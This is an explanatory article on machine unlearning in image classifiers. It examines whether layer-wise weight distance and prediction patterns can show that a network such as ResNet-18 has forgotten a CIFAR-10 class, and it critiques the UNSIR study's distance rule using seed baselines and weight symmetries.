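# Weight Distance and Prediction Patterns as Evidence That a Classifier Has Unlearned a Class

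## What it means to unlearn a class, and why low accuracy does not prove it

Machine unlearning means altering a trained machine-learning model so that some of its training data no longer influences it. The first motivation was privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and comparable laws in California and Canada let people demand that a company erase their personal data, but a company that deletes someone's photographs from its servers may still be running a model that learned from them. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) starts from that legal demand. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons for unlearning, such as correcting a model that learned from erroneous data.

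In class unlearning, the data to remove is every example with a particular label. In face recognition, for example, each person is a class, and when someone asks to be removed, the operator has to remove that person's face from the model without making it worse at recognizing everyone else. Someone then has to check that the class is gone. In 2021 four researchers proposed two checks that need little computation. The first measures how far each layer's weights have moved from the original model. The second counts how often the altered model gives each remaining label to images of the removed class.

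### From image to label

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training starts with random values for the weights in those sums, runs labelled images through the network in small batches, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One full pass over the training images is an epoch.

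By the upper layers, the pixels have become a list of features, numbers that summarise whatever in the image helps to tell the classes apart. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The last layer, the classification head, holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes one score per class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The head can only draw flat boundaries between classes. The lower layers therefore have to arrange images so that flat boundaries are enough, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and these layers hold most of what a classifier has learned about a class.

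Much of the evidence on class unlearning comes from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, and no image belongs to two classes. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

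### The original, retrained and unlearned models

Suppose automobile is the class to forget. The original model learned from all 50,000 training images. The retrained model has the same architecture but started again from random weights and learned only from the 45,000 images of the other nine classes, the retained classes. The unlearned model is the original after some unlearning method has changed its weights. Forget accuracy is the share of the 1,000 automobile test images that a model labels "automobile", and retain accuracy is the share of the other 9,000 test images that it labels correctly.

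Researchers usually treat the retrained model as the reference for success because it was trained without any automobile images. Bourtoule and colleagues use the same reference in their definition, under which a method unlearns data if training on the data and then unlearning it yields the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because training is random. The order of the images varies from run to run, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Different weights therefore do not imply different training data, as Bourtoule and colleagues note. The randomness also helps explain why nobody can simply subtract a class from a finished model. Each update depends on all the updates before it, so the automobile images affect every update that follows them.

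The goal of unlearning is to match the retrained model, which may still classify some of the removed data correctly. If the request covers only a hundred automobile images, a retrained model will still label most of them correctly, since it was trained on thousands of others. If the request covers the whole class, the target for forget accuracy is zero, because the retrained model was never trained to predict the label "automobile".

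Retraining takes as much computation as the original training, and each new request requires it again. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) calls retraining "exact unlearning" and uses "inexact unlearning" for methods that aim to remove most of the information with much less computation. Inexact methods are awkward to check. Researchers who work with small datasets can train a reference model for comparison, but an operator who chose an inexact method to avoid retraining has no such model.

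### Why zero forget accuracy is weak evidence

A model that still labels cars as automobiles has not unlearned the automobile class, so high forget accuracy shows that unlearning failed. Low forget accuracy does not prove that it succeeded. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Suppose the operator tries to make the classifier forget the digit 9 by deleting the score for 9 from its output. Every image of a 9 now receives a label from 0 to 8, so forget accuracy is zero, but the network may still hold everything it learned about nines.

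In ResNet-18, a network that many of these studies use, subtracting a large constant from the automobile bias reduces forget accuracy to zero and leaves every feature unchanged. That bias is only one of roughly eleven million parameters. Gao and colleagues note that, in general, when a classifier gets a class wrong, the fault may lie in the features or in the head, and we cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

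Even a perfect match with the retrained model's outputs would not prove that a model has unlearned a class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned model can agree with a retrained one on every image in the dataset while its internal features follow a different distribution. This is plausible in ResNet-18, which computes its ten CIFAR-10 logits from 512 features. The features can therefore shift in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Information about automobiles could lie along those directions without affecting the output.

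The theorem establishes only that such a model exists. It does not show that any unlearning method produces one, and features that differ from a retrained model's may contain nothing about automobiles. But it does mean that clean features cannot be inferred from clean outputs. Recent papers use several names for the failure in which the outputs are clean but the features are not. *Erase at the Core* (2026) uses "superficial forgetting", and Gao and colleagues contrast "shallow" with "deep" unlearning. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses forget accuracy only to check that the model has stopped predicting the class, and bases its main analysis on tests of the features.

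Golatkar and colleagues offer a more general way to think about all such checks. They call anything that an attacker might compute from a model's weights $w$ a readout function, $f(w)$. Let $S$ be the unlearning procedure, $D$ the full training set and $D_r$ the retained part of it. Forgetting succeeds with respect to $f$ when

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0$$

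for some procedure $S_0$ that makes no use of the forgotten data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In words, someone who sees only the readout cannot do better than chance at guessing whether the model ever trained on the forgotten data. Forget accuracy is one readout among a great many. If the weights themselves pass the test then every readout passes, but the reverse does not hold, and a model that passes on forget accuracy may fail on the next thing someone thinks to compute.

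### Residual information and exposure

Checks on an unlearned model can test for residual information or for exposure, and papers often conflate the two. Residual information is knowledge of the forgotten class that remains in the weights or features. A model has an exposure problem if an outsider can tell from it that someone removed a class, or which class it was.

A model can lose its knowledge of a class without predicting like a model retrained without that class, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model's owner has removed automobile features from every layer, but the model now labels every car a frog. Anyone who tests it on a few dozen photographs of cars will suspect tampering, even though it retains no knowledge of them. Another model might keep all its automobile features but have a head that reproduces a retrained model's predictions. Those predictions would raise no suspicion,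 yet someone with access to the weights could restore the class with little effort. A person who asked to be removed from a face-recognition system may care about both problems, but they need different remedies.

Unlearning studies often use two direct tests for residual information, relearn time and linear probes. Relearn time is how much further training the unlearned model needs to recover its old accuracy on the forgotten class. If a few epochs are enough, the model probably still contained information about the class. The result depends on the learning rate and on the accuracy that the experimenter counts as recovery, so Goel and colleagues warn against comparing relearn times between methods that train differently. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features, using labelled images of all ten classes, to test whether those features still separate automobiles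 from the rest. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes as a general tool, compare them to thermometers because they measure the model without altering it.

The central idea about exposure is the Streisand effect, named after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In unlearning, it means that removing something makes it more conspicuous than it would be in a model that never saw it. Golatkar and colleagues brought the term into the field to describe clumsy methods that leave a model's confidence on the forgotten images unlike that of any normally trained model.

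### UNSIR and the two diagnostics

*Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, by Tarun, Chundawat, Mandal and Kankanhalli, first posted in 2021, proposed the two checks alongside an unlearning method called UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair). UNSIR works under a restriction called zero-glance, which means the operator has already deleted the forgotten images and may not use them even for unlearning. The method replaces them with noise. An optimiser makes this noise by adjusting a block of random pixel values to raise the original model's error for the forgotten class, while the model's weights stay frozen and a penalty keeps the values from growing too large. The impair step then trains the model for one epoch, at a high learning rate, on copies of the noise mixed with a sample of retained images. This is meant to damage the weights that the class relied on. The repair step trains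 the model for one more epoch on the retained images alone, to restore accuracy on the other classes.

This procedure does not guarantee that the class is gone. For simpler models, such as linear ones, mathematicians can bound how much information remains. Tarun and colleagues had no such bound for UNSIR on deep networks, so they gathered empirical evidence instead. They measured relearn time in addition to the two accuracies, and they wanted other kinds of evidence.

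Membership inference, a test that predicts from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set, was an obvious candidate. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced it for neural networks in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's outputs on images from its training set from its outputs on new images.

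Tarun and colleagues decided against it, citing *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020), which examined how often such tests raise false alarms. One attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier looked strong because 87% of the images it flagged were training images. But it also flagged 64% of the images the classifier had never seen. This weakness was easy to miss because the evaluation included five training images for every unseen one. Rezaei and Liu attribute the false alarms to the classifiers, which respond in much the same way to seen and unseen images as long as they label them correctly.

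This is a reasonable ground for caution, but not a decisive one here. Rezaei and Liu studied only naturally trained models and warned that models might behave very differently after unnatural manipulation during training, which arguably includes impairing a network with noise. A better reason for Gao and colleagues to leave the test out is that it suits requests about individual records, while the concern in class unlearning is whether knowledge of the class can come back. The original model recognises automobiles that were never in its training set, and unlearning has to remove this general ability.

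Tarun and colleagues instead added two checks, one on the weights and one on the predictions. Layer-wise weight distance compares each layer of the unlearned model with the same layer of the original, and they present it as a clue to how much information about the class remains. Earlier studies also used weight distance, but measured it between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The prediction distribution records how the unlearned model's labels for forgotten-class images spread over the retained classes. They meant it to detect exposure, since a model that repeatedly gives such images a single retained label may reveal that something is missing. In practice they used each check for both purposes, taking a very large weight distance as a possible sign of the Streisand effect and scattered predictions as proof that the information was gone.

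Both checks take little compute, since neither requires further training of the unlearned model. Establishing what a normal result would be takes more. Yong and colleagues observe that comparing an unlearned model with the original reveals only how much it has changed, and that judging whether the change is consistent with forgetting requires a comparison with retrained models. Tarun and colleagues also compare their results with those of a retrained model, although unlearning is meant to avoid retraining.

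## How layer-wise weight distance is computed and read

Computing a layer-wise weight distance requires the weights of two models but no images. The models must share an architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. To compare an unlearned ResNet-18 with the original, one subtracts the first layer's weights in one model from those in the other and reduces the differences to a single number, then repeats this for every later layer, up to the classification head. Plotting these numbers in order of depth gives a curve that shows where in the network the weights changed. Tarun and colleagues plot two such curves on the same axes with a logarithmic scale, one for the UNSIR model's distance from the original and one for the retrained model's distance from the original.

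### Three ways to measure how far a layer moved

In their list of metrics, Tarun and colleagues describe the check only in words, as the distance between individual layers. Their appendix uses Euclidean distance, the usual choice. Write $w_{\ell,i}$ for weight $i$ of layer $\ell$ in the original model, $w'_{\ell,i}$ for the same weight in the other model, and $n_\ell$ for the number of weights in the layer. The Euclidean distance is

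$$d_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} (w'_{\ell,i} - w_{\ell,i})^2}$$

Because $d_\ell$ adds up contributions from every weight, a large layer can have a large distance even if none of its weights moved much. The mean squared difference, $m_\ell = d_\ell^2 / n_\ell$, corrects for layer size by averaging over the weights. The relative distance, $r_\ell = \lVert \Delta w_\ell \rVert / \lVert w_\ell \rVert$, divides $d_\ell$ by the Euclidean norm of the layer's original weights. A relative distance of 0.1 means that the norm of the change is a tenth of the norm of the original weights.

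The choice of distance measure can reverse the conclusion about which layer changed more. Suppose a small layer has nine weights that each move by 0.1, and a large layer has a million weights that each move by 0.001. The Euclidean distances are 0.3 for the small layer and 1.0 for the large one, so the large layer seems to have changed more. The mean squared differences are 0.01 and 0.000001, so the small layer seems to have changed ten thousand times as much. The relative distance could be greater for either layer, depending on how large the weights were initially.

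Layers in real networks differ greatly in size. In the version of ResNet-18 usually trained on 32-by-32 images, the first layer has 1,728 weights, and each of the largest layers, near the output, has 2,359,296. If unlearning moved every weight by the same amount, the Euclidean distance would still be about 37 times greater in those late layers than in the first. Someone could easily mistake that for evidence that unlearning acted mainly on the late layers.

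Relative distance has the best theoretical support. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) proves that the relative changes in the layers together limit how much the network's output can change, for plain fully connected networks that meet certain conditions. Constants aside, the limit grows with the product of $(1 + r_\ell)$ over all layers, so small changes compound with depth. For example, if each of 18 layers changes by 10%, the product is $1.1^{18}$, or about 5.6. Because this is only an upper limit, large relative distances can accompany either a large change in what the network computes or hardly any.

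The formula matters much less when comparing two models within the same layer, as Tarun and colleagues do. Both distances are measured from the same original model, so $n_\ell$ and $\lVert w_\ell \rVert$ are the same for both, and the model that is further away by one formula is also further away by the other two. Only the size of the gap changes, since squaring turns a factor of two into a factor of four.

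Some studies combine the layers into a single norm for the whole network, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell d_\ell^2}$, which loses the main advantage of the check, showing where the weights changed. For example, if a large constant, say 20, is subtracted from the automobile bias, the layer-wise curve is zero everywhere except in the head, so the trick is obvious. The whole-network norm is 20, about a quarter of the distance between Tarun and colleagues' original and retrained ResNet-18, and it doesn't show that the entire change is in a single bias.

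*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses an even coarser summary. It makes one histogram of all the weights in the unlearned model and another for the retrained model, then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The paper acknowledges that matching histograms would not establish that the models have the same weights or behave the same way. For example, randomly shuffling all of a network's weights would ruin the network but leave its histogram unchanged.

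### Distance from the original and distance to the retrained model

The distance from the original model measures how much unlearning changed the weights, and the distance to a retrained model measures how close unlearning came to that reference. The two sometimes share a name. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, defines "layer-wise distance" as a single norm over the whole network between the unlearned and retrained models, with zero as the ideal. A distance of zero from the original model would instead mean that unlearning had changed nothing.

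Most of the literature uses the distance to a retrained model. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on an unlearning competition, lists it among the measures of forgetting quality, as does the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) still counts distances among the most common evaluation tools, and cites theoretical work that applies them to linear models and logistic regression, where they are well suited. With standard regularisation, logistic regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, whereas a deep network has many good ones, so retraining a logistic regression always leads to the same weights, and the distance to them measures the error left by unlearning.

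Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, make the most careful case for weight distance, which they call verification error. Two networks with identical weights have identical outputs, and on any finite dataset the outputs converge as the weights do. But networks with identical outputs can have different weights, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights and not the outputs. A model can therefore behave exactly like the retrained one and still be far from it in weight distance. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) calls the measure "common but flawed" partly for this reason, and compares outputs instead. Thudi and colleagues also raise a practical objection, which is that anyone who has a retrained model to measure against could use that model instead.

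Their answer is a substitute that requires no retraining. They write out the updates of an ordinary training run and separate the part of an image's influence that is easy to subtract afterwards from the part that is not. The estimated size of the second part, which they call unlearning error, is

$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert}{t} \cdot \sigma_{\text{avg}} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

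Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the number of training steps, $w_0$ the weights at the start of training and $w_t$ the weights at the end. $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ measures how sharply the error surface curves along the training path. The formula contains another weight distance, which is how far the original model's weights moved during training. Thudi and colleagues found that unlearning error correlated strongly with verification error in the settings they considered relevant. But an operator can calculate unlearning error before unlearning anything, so it predicts how hard unlearning will be and cannot show whether a given attempt worked. They also studied the removal of single examples, not whole classes.

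Even the full verification error did not increase with the score from another common test, membership inference. Thudi and colleagues varied the training settings to produce 27 sets of original, retrained and unlearned models, and compared verification error with the membership-inference score for the removed image. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. If both measured how much of the image's influence remained, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

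Goel and colleagues argue that closeness to one retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for unlearning. It is not necessary because a network with randomised weights retains nothing from the forgotten data, yet may be arbitrarily far from the retrained model. To show that it is not sufficient, they prove that two linear networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and in test error, yet differ almost as much as possible in fairness and in robustness to deliberately altered inputs. This is compatible with the convergence result of Thudi and colleagues, which concerns numerical outputs, because a slight change in those outputs can let one score overtake another and so change the predicted label.

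Goel and colleagues add that raw distances cannot be compared between architectures, or between training runs that penalise large weights to different degrees. A distance of 40 in one network may be a bigger change than 160 in another. Each distance therefore needs a reference value from the same network, and Tarun and colleagues use the distance that retraining produces.

### The two-sided rule

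Tarun and colleagues measure weight distance from the original model and say that the unlearned model's distance should be comparable to the retrained model's. A lower distance indicates ineffective unlearning, while a much higher one may point to a Streisand effect and possible information leaks. They do not say how much lower or higher the distance must be to support either conclusion.

The first half of the rule is plausible. A layer that has not moved still gives the same output for the same input, so if almost nothing in the network has moved, the knowledge of the class is probably still there. The bias trick is the clearest example. But this does not show that a layer has to move as far as it would in retraining. Retraining also involves learning the nine retained classes again, so much of the distance it produces may be unrelated to automobiles.

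The case for the second half is weaker. The Streisand effect concerns what an outsider can notice, and Golatkar and colleagues looked for it in the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the classes. An outsider needs both models to compute the distance between them, and anyone who has both doesn't need the distance, because the original still recognises the class. A very large distance could mean that unlearning damaged the network in ways that show up in its predictions, but then it is better to examine the predictions directly.

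In their survey, Li and colleagues describe an index for relearn time that can also be too low or too high. It is the unlearned model's relearn time divided by the retrained model's. A model counts as recovered once it is within a chosen margin of the original accuracy. A ratio near 1 is good, a much lower ratio suggests leftover information, and a much higher ratio suggests large changes to the weights and a possible Streisand effect.

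A model can satisfy the weight-distance rule exactly and still be far from the retrained model. The rule fixes only the unlearned model's distance from the original, so when distance is measured over the whole network, all models that satisfy the rule lie on a sphere centered on the original. The retrained model is also on this sphere. If unlearning moves the weights by the right distance but at right angles to the direction of the retrained model, the unlearned and retrained models are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as each is from the original.

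### What the published distances show

We can test the rule on UNSIR itself using an appendix to Tarun and colleagues' paper. It gives Euclidean distances between the original, unlearned and retrained models on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and for AllCNN, a smaller network made up of convolutions (filters that slide across the image). Airplane was the only forgotten class. The last two columns are calculated from the published distances.

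| Network and number of forgotten classes | Original to unlearned | Original to retrained | Unlearned to retrained | First distance ÷ second | Cosine of angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one class | 164.06 | 81.96 | 185.14 | 2.00 | −0.02 |
| ResNet-18, seven classes | 91.53 | 70.59 | 116.93 | 1.30 | −0.02 |
| AllCNN, one class | 41.44 | 78.38 | 92.5 | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| AllCNN, seven classes | 34.85 | 69.39 | 78.29 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

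When UNSIR removed one class, it moved ResNet-18 twice as far from the original model as retraining did, and AllCNN only about half as far. Taken literally, the rule makes the first result a possible Streisand effect and the second a sign of ineffective unlearning, but forget accuracy was 0% in both networks and relearn times were also good. Tarun and colleagues measured relearn time using 500 randomly drawn training images per epoch. The unlearned ResNet-18 took 90 epochs, against 77 for the retrained model, and both AllCNN models needed more than 100. Without the margin, the relearn-time index for ResNet-18 is about 1.17, which is close to the ideal.

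All four results would pass the rule if we counted any distance between half and double the retrained model's as comparable, but many failed attempts at unlearning might pass too. The table doesn't give distances for the two weaker methods in the same study, which would have been useful controls. One of them, fine-tuning on the retained images, left ResNet-18 with 24.55% forget accuracy and a relearn time of 8 epochs. Without its distance from the original model, we cannot tell whether this clearly unsuccessful method would have passed.

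In both networks, removing seven classes moved the weights less than removing one, and the retrained models show the same pattern. If distance measured how much a model had forgotten, removing more classes should have moved the weights further.

Tarun and colleagues describe their layer-wise curves more favourably than the table suggests. They write that UNSIR's distances follow a trend similar to retraining's, and in the figure caption they call them "comparable or higher". A logarithmic scale makes the distances look closer than they are, because a factor of two takes up only a tenth of the height of an axis that covers three powers of ten. The caption is also hard to reconcile with the AllCNN rows. When AllCNN forgot one class, the network as a whole moved only 0.53 times as far as in retraining, so at least one layer must have moved no more than 0.53 times as far, assuming that the figure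 and the table describe the same models. Tarun and colleagues also treat a higher distance as a good result in the caption, although by the rule in the text a much higher one is a warning.

The third column shows that, in every row, the unlearned model is further from the retrained model than the original was. For one class in ResNet-18, the distance grew from 81.96 to 185.14. This is a problem for the other way of reading weight distance, in which a smaller distance to the retrained model is better. By that standard, the original model does better than UNSIR in all four cases, even though it still recognises the class.

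The three distances also reveal the direction of the movement, provided that each is a single norm over all the network's weights. The table's caption suggests this by referring to the "parameter set", but the accompanying text speaks of distances between "respective layers", so the calculation is conditional. Let $a$ be the distance from original to unlearned, $b$ from original to retrained, and $c$ from unlearned to retrained. By the law of cosines, the angle $\theta$ at the original satisfies

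$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - c^2}{2ab}$$

A cosine of 1 would mean that unlearning moved the weights straight towards the retrained model, 0 that it moved them at right angles to that direction, and −1 that it moved them directly away. For one class, the cosine is −0.02 in ResNet-18 and −0.11 in AllCNN, or angles of about 91 and 96 degrees. UNSIR moved the ResNet-18 weights by 164 units, but along the line joining the original model to the retrained one, they moved about 4 units away from the retrained model.

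Expecting exactly the same direction may be too strict, since even a second retrained model would not lie in exactly the same direction from the original as the first. But the cosine between their displacements would probably be above zero. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), a study of models that several parties train together without pooling their data, reports a distance of 141.8 between a retrained model and the original, and 141.9 between two retrained models. If the second retrained model was also about 142 from the original, the three form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the cosine is about 0.5. This is expected because every fresh run discards the original's weights, which gives the displacements of any two fresh runs a shared component. UNSIR starts from the original's weights, and its displacement shows no sign of this component.

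### Many gold standards

Tarun and colleagues noticed that their UNSIR model was far from the retrained one. They argue that a deep network has so many free parameters that many different settings of the weights could count as successfully unlearned. The retrained model is one of these, so they see no special reason to treat it as the "gold standard". In their view, a model close to it may well have unlearned the class, but models far from it can be equally good. They take UNSIR as evidence of this, since it does well on their other tests despite its distance.

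Many weight settings can count as unlearned, as Goel and colleagues' example of a randomised network supports. Golatkar and colleagues' definition of forgetting also allows this, because the reference can be any procedure that doesn't use the forgotten data. But UNSIR has not necessarily found one of these settings. It starts from weights that the forgotten images helped to shape, so someone still has to show that the images' influence is gone. Tarun and colleagues' evidence is good performance on the other tests, so their conclusion is only as strong as those tests. Their claim that changing the weights in any direction can erase the information is too strong, because changing only the automobile bias erases nothing from the features.

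The argument also undermines their own rule. If the retrained model is only one of many acceptable models, there is no obvious reason for an unlearned model to match its distance from the original. The rule could still hold if all acceptable models lay at roughly the same distance from the original. But if UNSIR succeeded in both networks, as Tarun and colleagues believe, acceptable distances range from half the retrained model's distance to double it. They even warn in their introduction that comparing an unlearned model's weights with a retrained model's may give little information about the quality of unlearning.

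A weaker version of the rule does not require the retrained model. If the weights have barely moved in any layer below the head, the features have barely changed, and an operator should suspect that the class is only hidden. Larger distances are harder to interpret, because weights can move a long way for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

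## Why weights differ for reasons unrelated to forgetting

Two classifiers can make the same predictions and have very different weights. The difference comes partly from chance and the settings of the training run, and partly from the structure of neural networks, in which many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. These factors contribute to the distance between an original model and a retrained one but are unrelated to the forgotten class.

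### Chance and training settings

A training run's random seed is a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues point out that two runs with the same initial weights and data order can still end at different weights, because the hardware's arithmetic varies slightly between runs.

The length of training and the learning rate also affect how much the weights differ. Thudi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-19, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for five epochs. Their unlearning error, which estimates how far an unlearned model's weights will be from a retrained model's, grew almost in proportion to the number of training steps. It also grows with the square of the learning rate in their formula, if everything else stays the same.

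Training length may explain why, in the UNSIR distances, removing seven classes moved the weights less than removing one. A model retrained on three classes of CIFAR-10 has 15,000 images instead of the 45,000 in nine classes, so it makes a third as many updates over the same number of epochs. UNSIR also makes fewer updates when fewer images are retained. Fewer updates would tend to produce a shorter distance, however much the model had forgotten.

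Weight decay is a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to discourage large weights. Its effect on distance is easiest to see by writing out the square of the distance between two weight vectors:

$$\lVert w - w' \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert w' \rVert^2 - 2\, w \cdot w'$$

If two runs end with nearly uncorrelated weights, the last term is close to zero, and the distance is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of either vector. The distance then mainly measures how large the weights are. Stronger weight decay would reduce it without making what the two models have learned any more similar.

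### Different weights, same function

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is enough to show how far weights can move without any effect. Let

$$f(x) = 1 \cdot \max(0, 3x) + 5 \cdot \max(0, -x)$$

The weights into the hidden units are 3 and −1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 5. They form the vector $(3, -1, 1, 5)$, which has length 6. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the vector to $(-1, 3, 5, 1)$. The network then adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so $f(2)$ is still 6 and $f(-2)$ is still 10. But every weight has changed by 4, so the distance between the two vectors is 8. Setting all four weights to zero would make the network output 0 for every input, yet the distance from the original weights would be only 6.

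Rescaling can move the weights even further. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives $(30, -1, 0.1, 5)$. The function is unchanged, because $0.1 \cdot \max(0, 30x)$ equals $\max(0, 3x)$, but the weights have moved by about 27. *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) describes both changes for convolutional networks, where they apply to whole filters. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) adds that flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit does not change the function in networks that use tanh instead of $\max(0, \cdot)$.

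Many networks, including ResNet-18, also contain normalisation layers, which allow the incoming weights to be rescaled without a compensating change in the outgoing weights. A batch normalisation layer takes a unit's weighted sums over a batch of images, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the small network normalises the first unit's sums in this way, and a batch contains the inputs −1, 0 and 1. With an incoming weight of 3, the sums are −3, 0 and 3, and the normalised values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With an incoming weight of 30, the sums are ten times larger, but so is their standard deviation, so the normalised values are the same. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the values differ very slightly.) Weight decay can therefore shrink the weights before a normalisation layer while the layer's output stays the same. Dividing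 the weight distance by the size of the original weights does not correct for this, since changing the weight from 3 to 30 still gives a relative distance of 9.

Retraining from a new seed almost always changes the order of the hidden units. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that every ordering of the units is equally likely at the end of training if the initial weights in each layer are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is because reordering the units before training gives the same trained network with its units reordered. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ orderings, so two independent runs will almost never arrive at the same one.

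*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) uses a similar argument to suggest that training can end at a huge number of points that are far apart. It notes an exception when the reordered networks are identical, as they are if training drives every weight to zero.

Models trained from different seeds can be very similar apart from the order of their units. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) compares the singular values of each layer in ten models that differ only in their seed. Singular values describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions, and they do not depend on the order of the units. In the hidden layers, they were very close across all ten models.

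This is a problem for the rule that an unlearned model should be about as far from the original as a retrained model is. UNSIR starts from the original model, so it should leave the units in the same order. A model retrained from a new seed has a different order, which may account for much of its distance from the original. An edit that removed every trace of automobiles and changed nothing else could therefore move the weights much less than retraining does, and the rule would wrongly classify it as ineffective.

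### The missing baseline

To find out how much of the distance between an original and a retrained model is due to the missing class, we need the distance between two models trained on the same data with different seeds. If the original and retrained models are 82 apart, and two original models with different seeds are 80 apart, hardly any of the 82 is due to the missing automobile class. The UNSIR distances have no such baseline.

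*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* reports a similar comparison, in which two retrained models were as far from each other as a retrained model was from the original. Removing the data therefore did not visibly increase the distance beyond the baseline.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the baseline in a language model, not an image classifier. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, using eight seeds. Models trained on the same text with different seeds ended with weights 532.9 apart on average. Corresponding layers were still very similar by a measure that ignores rotations of the features, scoring from 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1, although their activations had almost nothing in common when compared unit by unit.

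For each seed, Speck and Shepard left one model unaltered and changed three others by replacing one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Until then the four models were bit-for-bit identical. By the end of training, the altered models were on average 235.0 away from the unaltered model with the same seed, which is 44% of the distance between seeds.

The content of the new row made almost no difference to the distance. The average was 233.4 when the row included a passage about a real person, 236.9 when the passage was about an invented person, and 234.8 when the row included random characters. Distance also did not track how well the models predicted the passage over time. Fifty steps after the replacement, models trained on one of the two prose passages predicted it measurably better than models that were not, yet their weights were only about 1.4 away from the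 twin's. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, but the distance had grown to more than 230. They warn against using weight distance to verify unlearning.

Their study covers one model size and one moment of interference, and the numbers will be different for image classifiers. But it suggests that giving the retrained model the same seed as the original does not solve the problem, since a tiny change in the data can lead to a large distance between the weights. A better control would retrain from the original's seed after removing 5,000 images at random from all ten classes. That model would still recognise automobiles, so if it ended as far from the original as a model retrained without them, the distance could not measure the loss of the class.

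A single retrained model is also an unreliable reference. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) retrain a few models with different seeds and check whether the unlearned model falls within their range. They compare the scores of linear probes, but the same approach would work for weight distances. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes a more thorough alternative that compares whole distributions of weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This accounts for the randomness of training but takes more computation because it requires many models.

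The seed used to train the original model also affects unlearning results. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. When UNSIR removed a whole class, the training seed contributed an average of 38.6 to the variance of forget accuracy, while the randomness in UNSIR itself contributed 22.9 (standard deviations of about 6 and 5 percentage points). Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring UNSIR's average forget accuracy with a 95% confidence interval one point wide would take, on average, 736 original models with three unlearning runs each. They measured accuracy, not weights, but a weight distance based on a single original model deserves similar caution.

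### Six methods at nearly the same distance

The SUPREME experiments by Andreou and colleagues let readers compare weight distance with forget accuracy across several unlearning methods and ten seeds. The experiments used Pins Face Recognition, a dataset of 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities, and removed one person at a time, for five people. Andreou and colleagues trained one network, a ResNet-18, from scratch. They fine-tuned the other, a larger vision transformer (ViT) that divides an image into patches, from a publicly available model.

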